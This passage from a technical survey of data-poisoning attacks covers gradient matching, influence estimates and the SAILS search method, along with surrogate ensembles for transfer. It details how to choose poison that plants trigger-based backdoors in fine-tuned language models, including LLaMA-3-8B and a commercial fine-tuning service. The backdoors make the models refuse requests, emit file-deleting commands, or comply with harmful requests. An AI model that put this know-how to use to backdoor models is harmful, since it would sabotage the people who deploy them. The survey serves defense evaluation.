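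Gradient matching can choose the wrong poison set when a defense changes the path that training takes. Suppose one set has a cosine of 0.9 on the frozen network but averages $-0.1$ along the defended path. Another set has a cosine of only 0.3 on the frozen network but keeps 0.2 along the defended path. Gradient matching would choose the first set and fail. Additional restarts wouldn't help, because the attacker also ranks their results by the cosine on the frozen network. In a full bilevel attack, the attacker trains the defended victim on each candidate and could discover that the second set works.

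A frozen network trained with the defense reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because it is still only one point on the training path. An evaluator can check for the problem by training one defended victim on the finished poison and recording the cosine similarity throughout, as Geiping and colleagues did without a defense. If the cosine similarity turns negative, the attack's failure is weak evidence that the defense would also stop a full bilevel attack.

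## Can estimates of each example's influence replace retraining?

Gradient matching shows an attacker which way a poisoned photo pushes the weights, but not how far they will move before the clean data counteracts the push. *Implicit differentiation* calculates that distance from the curvature of the training loss, again using only one trained network. The same calculation can score every training example by its estimated influence on the attacker's goal, so an attacker could choose poison from a list of candidates without training on any of them. In deep networks, however, these estimates are often wrong. Recent experiments on language models show that an attacker who also does real training runs can do much better than one who relies on the estimates alone.

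### Using curvature instead of training steps

Let $z$ again stand for all the pixel values of the poisoned photos, and $\theta(z)$ for the weights that training on them returns. If training has fully converged, the gradient of the training loss at those weights is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta(z), z) = 0$$

This holds for every $z$, because a victim who retrains on slightly different photos also ends at a point with zero gradient. The left side therefore doesn't change as $z$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is zero too. That derivative has two parts. The pixels change the gradient directly, and they also change it by moving the weights:

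$$M + H\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial z} = 0, \qquad M = \nabla_z\!\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

Solving for $\partial\theta/\partial z$ and multiplying by the gradient of the attacker's loss gives the metagradient:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{dz} = -M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

In the one-weight example, each training step moved the weight a tenth of the way towards $z$. This is gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, for which $H = 1$ and $M = -1$. If the attacker's loss is the final weight, the formula gives a derivative of 1, which is correct because the weight eventually reaches $z$, whereas unrolling two steps gave only 0.19. In the example with a steep and a flat direction, $H^{-1}$ multiplies the push by 1 in the steep direction and by 100 in the flat one,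 so the short-horizon bias disappears.

The attacker can solve $Hv = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for one vector $v$ instead of computing the whole inverse. Computing $-M^{\top}v$ then covers all 1.5 million pixel values of the 500 dog photos at once. The attacker also doesn't have to store or repeat earlier training steps, so memory doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The formula is exact if the training loss is twice differentiable, training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and $H$ is invertible there. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* explains that when the inner problem is strongly convex and smooth, it has only one solution and the metagradient always exists. Training a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights is such a problem.

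Deep networks violate these conditions. People usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so attackers evaluate the formula at whatever weights they have. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, its curvature there is zero and $H$ has no inverse. The loss also has many minima, and Mehra and Hamm point out that the metagradient depends on which one training finds. The formula describes how one minimum shifts when the poison changes, but a victim who trains with a different seed may reach a different minimum.

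### Approximating the inverse

*Conjugate gradient* is one of several ways to solve the linear system without forming $H$. It improves a guess for $v$ step by step, and each step requires one product of $H$ with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The number of steps grows with the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. The method isn't guaranteed to work if the loss curves downwards in some direction, as it can in a deep network.

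The *Neumann series* replaces the inverse with a sum:

$$H^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^k$$

Keeping only the first $K$ terms gives the same result as unrolling $K$ training steps, all at the final weights, so this method also has the short-horizon bias. In the flat direction from the earlier example, even 1,000 terms give less than two-thirds of the exact inverse. The crudest approximation replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally steep.

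*KFAC*, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, instead treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of the other. One matrix comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so KFAC only has to invert the two small matrices.

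*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* compares these approximations on linear regression with 100 data points, where the true inverse is easy to compute. The table shows their relative errors.

| Approximation | 10 weights | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Neumann series, 50 terms | 0.01% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 steps | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |
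| KFAC | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Conjugate gradient and the Neumann series work very well on the small problem but much worse when there are more weights than data points, as is usual in deep learning. The test favors KFAC, though, because KFAC's structural simplification is exact for linear regression, so its only errors come from random sampling. In a deep network, KFAC leaves out all interactions between layers.

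Attackers who use any of these methods usually also add a small constant, called *damping*, to every curvature so that the inverse doesn't become extremely large in flat directions. Damping brings back part of the bias. With a constant of 0.1, the response in the flat direction falls from 100 to about 9, which is roughly what unrolling 100 steps would give.

### Attacks built on the formula

Koh and Liang published an early attack of this kind in 2017, in a paper that did much to popularize influence functions in machine learning. Like Biggio and colleagues before them, they calculated the poison's effect from the conditions that hold at an exact optimum, a method that suits convex models. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tried to make the approach work on larger networks and complete datasets.

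Lu and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, that takes clean photos with their labels and returns poisoned versions, instead of adjusting each poisoned photo separately. At each update, they used conjugate gradient to compute the implicit gradient with respect to the generator's weights, changed those weights to raise the victim's loss on held-out photos, and then trained the victim for another 20 steps. One generator can produce any number of poisoned photos, so a larger poison budget doesn't lengthen the attack. The photos keep their correct labels, but there is no limit on how much the generator can change the images. Lu and colleagues first trained the generator to reproduce its input so that the poison would start out looking like ordinary photos.

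With 3% poison, Lu and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on handwritten digits by 1.1 percentage points in 75 hours. The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered it by 0.09 points. On CIFAR-10, using eight GPUs, Lu and colleagues' attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.0% to 89.4% in 162 hours, and an indiscriminate version of MetaPoison reduced it to 92.9% in 108 hours.

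In this attack, the victim model is not retrained from random weights until the final test. This is harmless for a linear model, because training has only one solution. In the poisoning experiment in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, methods that continued from earlier solutions did slightly better than one that started afresh. A deep network, however, may still be affected by earlier poison.

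The damage an attack does also depends heavily on the quality of the curvature estimate. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* repeats the attack with KFAC in place of conjugate gradient. On handwritten digits, the damage rose from 2.8 to 5.4 points for logistic regression and from 1.5 to 4.0 points for a small neural network. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points for a convolutional network, and the attack took 6.2 hours instead of 21.5. The victims, the budget and the goal were the same, so the original results had understated how vulnerable these models were, even logistic regression, which is convex.

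Simpler attacks can outperform the bilevel method even when it uses better curvature estimates. The KFAC paper also tests *unlearnable examples*, where small changes to all the training photos keep a model from learning anything useful from them. The KFAC method reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 42% in 3.8 hours, while a simpler method that doesn't solve the bilevel problem reduced it to 33% in less than half an hour. Gradient Cancelling, which Lu, Kamath and Yu published a year after their implicit attack, doesn't need an inverse Hessian either. With the same 3% budget, it did more than twice as much damage to ResNet-18 as the implicit attack, although it could use pixel values outside the normal range.

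Mehra and Hamm found a way to get the implicit gradient without solving the linear system. They adjust the poison and the weights together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, z)\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes weights at which training wouldn't stop. For a given $z$, the best weights satisfy $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \gamma H\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = 0$, so $\gamma\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ equals $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the pixels is $M^{\top}$ times this vector, which is the implicit formula. The attacker gradually raises $\gamma$, which brings the weights closer to a point where training would stop.

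Such a point could also be a maximum or a saddle point of the training loss. Mehra and Hamm therefore add some of the ordinary training loss at first to steer the weights towards a minimum. They tested the attack on a classifier that tells dogs from fish, adding a single altered photo to change the prediction for one target. The attack needed less distortion than an earlier one that only makes the poisoned photo's features resemble the target's. But the victim trained just one linear layer on top of fixed features, so the experiment avoided the difficulties of a deep inner problem.

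### Scoring examples one at a time

An attacker can also use the implicit formula to choose among ready-made examples. Let the adjustable quantity be the weight that training gives to example $i$, instead of its pixels. The mixed derivative $M$ is then the example's own gradient $g_i$, and a small increase in its weight lowers the attacker's loss at the rate

$$s_i = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^{\top}\, H^{-1} g_i$$

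An example's *influence* is an estimate of how much adding it to the training set would change the attacker's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker computes $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ once, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Each candidate then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with that vector. Testing 900 candidates by retraining would take 900 training runs.

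TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this practical for large models. It uses random projection to compress each gradient to a short list of numbers (512 in the experiments below), and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of clean examples. The matrix to invert then has only 512 rows and columns.

Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep learning, and the best existing estimator did poorly when Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on CIFAR-10. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested TRAK directly on poison for a language model. For each candidate, they trained the model on clean data plus that candidate alone and measured how well it learned the attacker's behavior. They then compared the resulting ranking of candidates with TRAK's.

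The rank correlation was 0.52 for one backdoor, 0.23 for a second and $-0.17$ for a third, where the candidates TRAK ranked highest were among the worst. Of the 15 candidates that TRAK placed in the top five across the three backdoors, only one belonged there. A likely reason is that TRAK uses gradients at a single set of weights, while the victim model trains for dozens of passes over the data and its weights end up far from that set.

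Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC fixes this particular problem by replacing the estimate with an exact metagradient through training. It takes more computation than TRAK, but one metagradient can score every candidate for a backdoor, because the attacker can average the loss over all triggered prompts. Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 to 19 scoring methods on each backdoor, but not MAGIC. They argue that even perfect scores for individual examples could lead to a poor choice of poison.

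### Why the best examples can make a weak set

In the experiments, the victim *fine-tunes* LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, by training it further on a small dataset. The first backdoor makes the model refuse any request that starts with a certain phrase about the date. The second makes it answer such requests with a command that deletes files, and the third makes it agree to harmful requests that follow a nonsense passphrase. Each poisoned example pairs an existing prompt, plus the trigger, with the attacker's fixed response, so the attacker chooses only which prompts to use.

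In the small version of the test, the attacker picks two, four or five prompts, depending on the backdoor, from a pool of 900 (800 for the harmful requests). The victim adds them to 100 or 200 clean examples. Nearly all earlier evaluations would have picked the prompts at random. Muhamed and colleagues found that attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which prompts were picked, with the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisons held fixed.

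There are about 27 billion ways to choose four prompts from 900, and a training run takes about three minutes, so trying every set to find the best one would take some 155,000 GPU-years. A shortcut is to score each prompt separately and take the four with the highest scores. Muhamed and colleagues identify two ways this can go wrong.

The first, *precision loss*, is the error in the individual scores, such as TRAK's misranking of single prompts. The second, *additivity loss*, comes from adding the scores up as if the prompts didn't affect one another. The attack success $R(S)$ of a poison set $S$ is the sum of a baseline $R_0$, an effect $a_i$ for each prompt in the set, an adjustment $b_{ij}$ for each pair, and further adjustments for larger groups:

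$$R(S) = R_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \dots$$

A method that adds up individual scores uses only the $a_i$ and omits the interactions $b_{ij}$, which are negative when two prompts teach the model much the same thing and positive when they complement each other. Suppose prompts A and B each raise success by 20 points alone but by only 25 together, while C and D each raise it by 10 points alone but by 50 together. Even with exact individual scores, an attacker using this method would choose A and B, although C and D together raise success by twice as much.

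The refusal backdoor shows such interactions. The four prompts that worked best individually gave 49% success together. Muhamed and colleagues then built a set one prompt at a time, testing every addition by training, and reached 76% with four prompts. Four copies of the best prompt gave 0%. The 76% set covers astronomy, literature, proverbs and recent news, which suggests that variety helps the model apply the backdoor to new requests.

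Muhamed and colleagues also point to a threshold in the number of poisons. In the set they built, success jumped from 0% with two prompts to 33% with three. This is weaker evidence for interactions, because the model might learn a little from each prompt separately and show the behavior only once the total is large enough. In that case, adding up accurate scores would still find the best set.

### Propose, score and audit

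An attacker can measure interactions between examples only by training on whole sets. Muhamed and colleagues call one training run and the test of attack success that follows it an *oracle query*. They ask how strong a poison set an attacker can find with a limited number of queries. Their method, SAILS, uses the query results to train a small language model, the scorer, to predict a poison set's effectiveness from its text.

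SAILS begins with 500 random sets and one oracle query for each. The scorer learns from the results. Then each round has the following steps:

1. Propose 500,000 new sets, usually by drawing prompts at random from the pool.
2. Score all of them, which takes about five minutes.
3. Audit ten sets with oracle queries, eight from the top of the ranking and two chosen at random.
4. Retrain the scorer on all results so far.

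At the end, the attacker keeps the best set that an oracle query has measured. The scorer therefore only has to rank one strong set high enough to be audited, even if it can't identify the best one. For example, if its predictions are never off by more than 5 points and the attacker audits the top of the ranking, the best audited set is at most 10 points worse than the best proposed one.

The scorer predicts the model's loss on the attacker's response to triggered prompts rather than the success rate. For the refusal backdoor, 82% of the random sets had a success rate of exactly zero, so success rates would have been of little use for training the scorer. The loss still shows which of these failed sets came closest to working.

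The table shows attack success on prompts not used in the selection. The influence method has the highest average success of the methods tested. It combines TRAK with a measure of how similarly the model represents the prompts.

| Method | Oracle queries | Refusal | Command | Harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Influence | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
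| Influence | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Influence scores are useful to an attacker who can do only a few training runs, since auditing the ten highest-ranked sets beats the average random set by 16 points. With 1,500 runs, however, influence did no better on average than guessing, doing better on the refusal backdoor and worse on the other two. An attacker who can do that many runs gains more by learning from them than by using them to check a fixed ranking.

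The 77% average slightly overstates SAILS's performance because it uses whichever search method worked best for each backdoor. When Muhamed and colleagues compared two of these methods, the plain version described above averaged 72%, still far higher than influence. Building the set one prompt at a time with real training runs reached 78%, but it takes up to 4,500 queries for five prompts and 3,600 for four.

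One small benchmark with 1,500 queries takes about 76 GPU-hours, nearly all of it for retraining, which Muhamed and colleagues price at $75 to $150. SAILS therefore still needs training runs, as the bilevel attack does, but each run provides enough information that 1,500 are sufficient out of billions of possibilities.

### How a higher score can mean a weaker attack

A larger pool of prompts should help an attacker, who can ignore the additions. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on SmolLM, a language model with 360 million weights, where a query takes only about a minute. They chose two prompts from a pool of 900, then two from a pool of 50,000. With the larger pool, the scores of TRAK's top-ranked sets rose, but the best success rate among its top ten fell from 36% to 16%. With SAILS, success rose from 60% to 68%.

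Random search reached about 44% in both pools, so the extra prompts weren't worse than the original ones. But an attacker who picks the highest scores gets both strong prompts and prompts whose scores are badly wrong. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 has an unusual gradient that gives it a very high score even though it is useless as poison. A pool of 900 probably contains none of these, while a pool of 50,000 contains about ten. Pairs of these ten then fill the top of the ranking, so an attacker who audits the ten top-ranked sets still finds nothing good.

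Random errors alone wouldn't necessarily cause this, because a higher score would still tend to mean a stronger prompt. Success falls when the largest errors are bigger than the real differences between prompts, and the attacker finds more such errors by searching harder.

The same thing happened when the attacker edited the poison's text to raise its TRAK score. The score roughly doubled for all three backdoors. Success rose from 38% to 69% for the refusal backdoor but stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two. The edited text often became a meaningless string of words. So raising the score can make a backdoor more successful, but the attacker can't tell from the score whether it has.

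The scorer in SAILS can also become unreliable when poison is optimized against it. When Muhamed and colleagues changed prompts one by one to raise the predicted success, actual success sometimes dropped below 10%. They also trained another language model to write poison that would score highly. On SmolLM, success stalled at 28% with a fixed scorer but reached 56% when they kept retraining the scorer on new results.

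Retraining helps because random examples rarely cover the region the attacker ends up searching. A random sample of 500 sets has only about a 1% chance of including any of the top 10 out of 500,000. Each audit adds a real result from that region. In a comparison with the same number of queries, choosing sets this way raised success by 3 to 8 points over labeling random ones.

The number of queries SAILS needed for its 68% on SmolLM is less clear, because the main text gives about 370 and an appendix gives about 1,068. A language model that learned to write poison from real training results reached 74% after about 6,500 queries, so SAILS used between a sixth and an eighteenth as many.

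### From small runs to large models

The attacker can also train the scorer on short runs and then apply it to longer ones. In the full version of the LLaMA test, the victim makes twice as many passes as in the small version, over several times as much clean data, and the attacker chooses nine or five prompts. A full run takes about 40 minutes, so 1,500 of them would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Training the scorer on small runs and auditing only ten sets at full scale takes about 82 GPU-hours.

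This gave success rates of 80%, 69% and 58% for the three backdoors, an average of 69%. Using the same compute on 120 random sets at full scale gave 52%. The advantage over influence estimates was large for the first two backdoors but small for the third, where a version of TRAK designed to avoid redundant prompts reached 56%.

Other substitutes for retraining did badly when Muhamed and colleagues used them to rank single prompts at full scale. Simulating one training step gave 15% on average and simulating five gave 31%, while random sets averaged 28%. A version of Gradient Cancelling gave 4%. These simplified versions only chose among existing prompts, so the results don't apply to attacks that optimize the poison itself.

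SAILS needs no access to the victim's weights, since the scorer takes only text as input and the oracle query returns only a measurement. Muhamed and colleagues used it to attack Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, through a commercial fine-tuning service. They mixed two poisoned examples with 200 clean ones, and used 100 queries on random sets and 100 on five rounds of audits. They then tested the ten pairs that the scorer ranked highest at the end. The best of these made the model refuse 72% of triggered requests, compared with 16% for the average random pair and 46% for the best of 200 random pairs.

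The 72% is slightly inflated, because Muhamed and colleagues picked the best of the ten using the same prompts on which they reported the result, and success varied by about 7 points between runs. The gap to random search is still much larger than that.

How much SAILS improves on random search depends on the task. For a model that writes shell commands, SAILS reached 67% with 1,200 queries, against 47% for random search. For a shopping agent that the attacker wants to steer towards a particular expensive pair of sneakers, SAILS reached 91% and random search 84%. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B transferred only modestly to nine other models. The best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random sets on six models for two of the backdoors and on four for the third.

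### Doubling the clean data

Most of these experiments use *full-batch* training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. Repeating a run then gives the same result, which makes the scorer easier to train. Victims normally use small random batches, and this difference reversed one of the findings.

Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data, a simple defense that dilutes the poison, and kept the poison sets they had already chosen. Under full-batch training, attack success fell to 0% for all three backdoors. With the same data but ordinary batches of 32 examples, it was as high as 71% on individual seeds. An evaluator who tested only full-batch training could have reported complete protection.

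They attribute the difference to the noise of small batches, but it could also come from the number of weight updates, which also differed. Both kinds of training made 50 passes over about 400 examples with the same learning rate, which means 50 updates with full batches and about 650 with batches of 32. Either way, an evaluator should run the oracle query with the training procedure that victims use, and with more than one seed.

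The poison in this test was also static, since Muhamed and colleagues chose it before doubling the clean data. They didn't run SAILS against filters or other active defenses. In principle, an evaluator could do so by including the defense in every oracle query. If the defense made each run ten times as long, 1,500 queries on the small benchmark would take 750 GPU-hours.

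## How are poisons made for a victim model the attacker has never seen?

An attacker who makes poison using a surrogate can't be sure it will work on the victim's network, which has a different seed and may have a different architecture. The seed alone can decide whether the attack succeeds. When Huang and colleagues trained 300 victims with different seeds on the same 500 poisoned dog photos, about half of them labeled the target bird a dog.

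The attacker's real objective is therefore an average over the training runs that the victim might carry out:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{a,s}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, \text{dog};\, \theta_{a,s}(P)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a$ stands for the victim's architecture and training settings, $s$ for the seed, and $\theta_{a,s}(P)$ for the resulting weights. Poison that works well on one surrogate can work poorly on this average, because it may exploit quirks of that surrogate's weights. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, but can approximate it with several surrogates or make a single surrogate behave more like the victim.

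### Working on many surrogates at once

The gradient from one surrogate contains a part that most networks share and a part specific to that surrogate. Averaging over $M$ independent surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the specific part by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. MetaPoison's 24 surrogates reduce the specific part to about a fifth, and halving that would take 96 surrogates. This may be why Huang and colleagues found that success rose with the number of surrogates but levelled off at around 24.

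MetaPoison's surrogates are also at different stages of training, and each trains for one more epoch after every poison update. A surrogate that finishes its schedule restarts from new random weights. About one surrogate restarts per update, so over 60 updates the attack uses about 80 sets of starting weights, rather than the 24 it would use without restarts.

When Huang and colleagues restarted the surrogates from their original weights instead of re-initializing them, success fell from 60% to 51%. They tested about 100 victims, so chance could explain much of the gap. But re-initialization takes no extra computation, whereas the ensemble multiplies the computation for every update by 24.

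### Simulating random crops and flips

Victims usually alter their photos at random during training, which is called augmentation. In the Witches' Brew experiments on CIFAR-10, the victim adds a four-pixel border to each photo, cuts out a square of the original size at a random position, and mirrors the result half the time. The square has nine possible positions in each direction and can be mirrored or not, so each photo has 162 versions. An attacker who tunes the pixels of only the original version prepares for only one of them.

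Geiping and colleagues tested the effect of data augmentation using one surrogate. Their poison always worked on victims that didn't augment their photos, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that did. They then applied a new random shift and flip to every poisoned photo at each of the 250 optimization steps, and differentiated through both operations to update the original pixels. Success against victims that augmented their photos rose to 91.25%. The standard errors of the two rates are 12 and 6 points respectively, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

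An ensemble of eight surrogates reached 79% without simulating the augmentation. A single surrogate with simulated augmentation did at least as well, and the simulation added almost no computation because each step still processes only one version of each photo.

### Retraining on the current poison

A surrogate trained on clean photos also differs from the victim because the poison affects the victim's weights from the start of training. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) reduced this difference in *Sleeper Agent* by retraining the surrogate while they made the poison.

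The attack is a backdoor whose trigger is a small colourful patch. The attacker keeps the patch out of the training data and alters 1% of the photos, by up to 16 levels per pixel, so that their gradients match those of patched photos with the wrong label. In the standard version, the attacker pauses four times during the 250 steps, retrains the surrogate on the dataset with the current poison in it, and continues with the new weights.

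This reintroduces the loop of a bilevel attack, but Sleeper Agent needs only a few training runs because it takes many gradient-matching steps between them. The table shows success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The number of training runs includes the first training of each surrogate and every retraining.

| Surrogates | Retrainings of each | Training runs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
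| 1 | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 71% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 86% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 87% |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 88% |

Retraining one surrogate four times appears to be a better use of computation than training four surrogates once. The gains beyond five training runs could be noise, because the standard errors are 4 to 7 points.

On ImageNet, retraining twice doubled the success rate from 22% to 44% when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned. Each retraining took 80 passes through more than a million photos, so it loses the time that Witches' Brew saved by using a downloaded network.

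### Preparing for the worst nearby network

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, use one surrogate but assume that the victim's weights will be somewhat less favourable to the attacker. They look for poison that still works after the worst small shift $v$ of the weights:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, \text{dog};\, \theta(P) + v\big)$$

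The attack approximates the worst shift in the surrogate's weights by moving them a distance $\rho = 0.05$ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest. For gradient matching, it computes the target's gradient at the shifted weights and matches the poison's gradient to it. With a frozen surrogate, this takes only one extra gradient computation.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the change raised the success of gradient matching from 35% to 48% with a limit of 8 levels, and from 73% to 80% with a limit of 16. In their comparison, it beat small ensembles and roughly matched larger ones that took much longer to run. Sharpness-aware methods have since spread beyond images. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) uses one against recommender systems, and *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) against models of computer code.

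He and colleagues measured 73% for ordinary gradient matching, well below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported. He and colleagues attribute the gap to longer training, since their victims made 160 passes through the data instead of 40. An attacker who doesn't know how long the victim will train may overestimate how well the attack will work, even with the right architecture.

### When the architecture is unknown

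Different architectures can respond very differently to the same poison. Geiping and colleagues made poison on ResNet-18 surrogates and tested it on MobileNet-V2, which is meant for phones, and VGG11, an older and simpler network. They then repeated the test with a mixed ensemble. The table shows success rates over 100 targets, with changes of up to 8 levels.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
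|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Adding three more copies of ResNet-18 as surrogates didn't raise the success rate against VGG11, but adding other architectures more than quadrupled it. Six surrogates take roughly six times as much computation as one, which would be about 480 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with almost 9,000 for MetaPoison.

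But the mixed ensemble includes every victim's architecture, so its results don't show how well the poison works on an unfamiliar one. Souri and colleagues tested this by leaving the victim's architecture out of the ensemble. The poison then succeeded 63% of the time on ResNet-18, 42% on MobileNet-V2 and 55% on VGG11. When they included it, the rates were 68%, 67% and 85%, although this ensemble also had six members instead of four. Retraining a single architecture worked less well than using several. Poison from one ResNet-18, retrained four times, succeeded only 29% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 32% on VGG11.

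Success can also depend on the direction of transfer. Huang and colleagues found that poison made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on other networks, including VGG13, but that poison made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. They suggest that VGG13 is a poor surrogate because it lacks batch normalization, and advise attackers to use the strongest architecture they have. Souri and colleagues instead had more success transferring from VGG to ResNet. Their poison worked 57% of the time from VGG11 to ResNet-18, but only 32% in the opposite direction. The attacks and exact networks differ, so both results may be right, but an attacker can't count on one architecture being the best surrogate in every case.

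For text, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports a more regular pattern. The attacker uses a surrogate to choose which training texts should carry the trigger. Texts chosen with one transformer, the design behind today's language models, worked well against other transformers, and generally better than texts chosen with an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word.

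### Attacks on a commercial service

Google's Cloud AutoML provided a test in which the attacker knew almost nothing about the victim. A customer uploads a dataset and chooses a training time and speed grade, and the service returns a model without revealing its architecture or training procedure.

Huang and colleagues uploaded a copy of CIFAR-10 containing poison they had made on ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% poison, or 250 photos, more than 15% of attacks succeeded, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The 250 photos came from a set of 5,000 that the attack had optimized together. In a separate test, 500 photos drawn from a larger set optimized together worked better than 500 optimized on their own. So an attacker doesn't need the victim to collect every poisoned photo.

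Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet and trained five models on it to see whether they would label one photo of an otter a Labrador retriever. One model gave that label as its top answer, and all five had it among their top five. The researchers changed 0.1% of the photos but allowed changes of up to 32 levels, four times the usual limit.

Both experiments show that poison can affect a system the attacker can't inspect. They cover few models, and only one target on ImageNet, so they provide little evidence of how often it would.

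### Victims that don't start from random weights

Many victims fine-tune a network that someone else has already trained, which can help or hurt the attacker. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew the exact starting weights and had a 100% success rate with about 25 poisoned photos, or 0.05% of the data. Against victims that started from random weights, attacks with 500 poisoned photos succeeded only 40% to 90% of the time.

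Pretraining protects the victim if the attacker expected random weights. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) using unlearnable examples, which alter every training photo. With one standard method, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 62%. The pretrained network reached 84% on clean data, and a method designed to transfer lowered that by less than two points.

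Using a pretrained surrogate was not enough to fix this. It lowered the victim's accuracy only from 62% to 60% with the standard method, and from 74% to 56% with another. Li and colleagues also had to change the objective, so that the alterations pull photos towards wrong labels strongly enough to override what the network learned in pretraining. This lowered the pretrained victim's accuracy to 14%.

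An attacker who can alter the whole dataset may find it easier to overcome a change of architecture alone. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) makes its alterations using one ResNet-18 and reports that they do more damage than earlier methods on seven other architectures, including two transformers. An attacker who controls only 1% of the photos can't expect the same results.

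### What a defense adds

If the victim uses a defense, the attacker should train the surrogates with it too, so each surrogate takes as long to train as the victim. In the example where a defense lengthens training from one minute to ten, training four surrogates and retraining each four times would take 200 GPU-minutes per target, plus the gradient matching. Ten targets would take about a day and a half on one GPU, far less than the 222 GPU-days of the full bilevel attack. The computation required is therefore not a good reason to leave the defense out of an attack on a small image classifier.

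Retraining also matters more when a defense reacts to the poison, because it shows the attacker which of the current poisoned photos a filter would remove. That set changes with the poison, so an attacker who retrains only once may rely for the remaining steps on photos the victim will never use.

Some defenses depend even more closely on the state of the network. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), the victim makes its own poison during training. For each batch, it runs five steps of gradient matching against the current network, then trains on the result with correct labels so that the network learns to resist such poison. To train a faithful surrogate, the attacker has to repeat all of this. The victim still has an advantage because it makes its poison on the actual network, which the attacker can only approximate.

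When Souri and colleagues tested filters, they made the poison as usual, without the filter, and applied the filter afterwards. Their surrogates were therefore adapted to the poison but not to the defense.

### When can an evaluator skip the surrogates?

Much of this computation goes into guessing things that an evaluator already knows. An evaluator testing a defense in the worst case can use the victim's own architecture, training length, augmentation and defense instead of a mixed ensemble. Engstrom and colleagues give the attacker the victim's learning algorithm in their metagradient attack. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* makes a similar assumption, except that the attacker doesn't know the initial weights or the batches.

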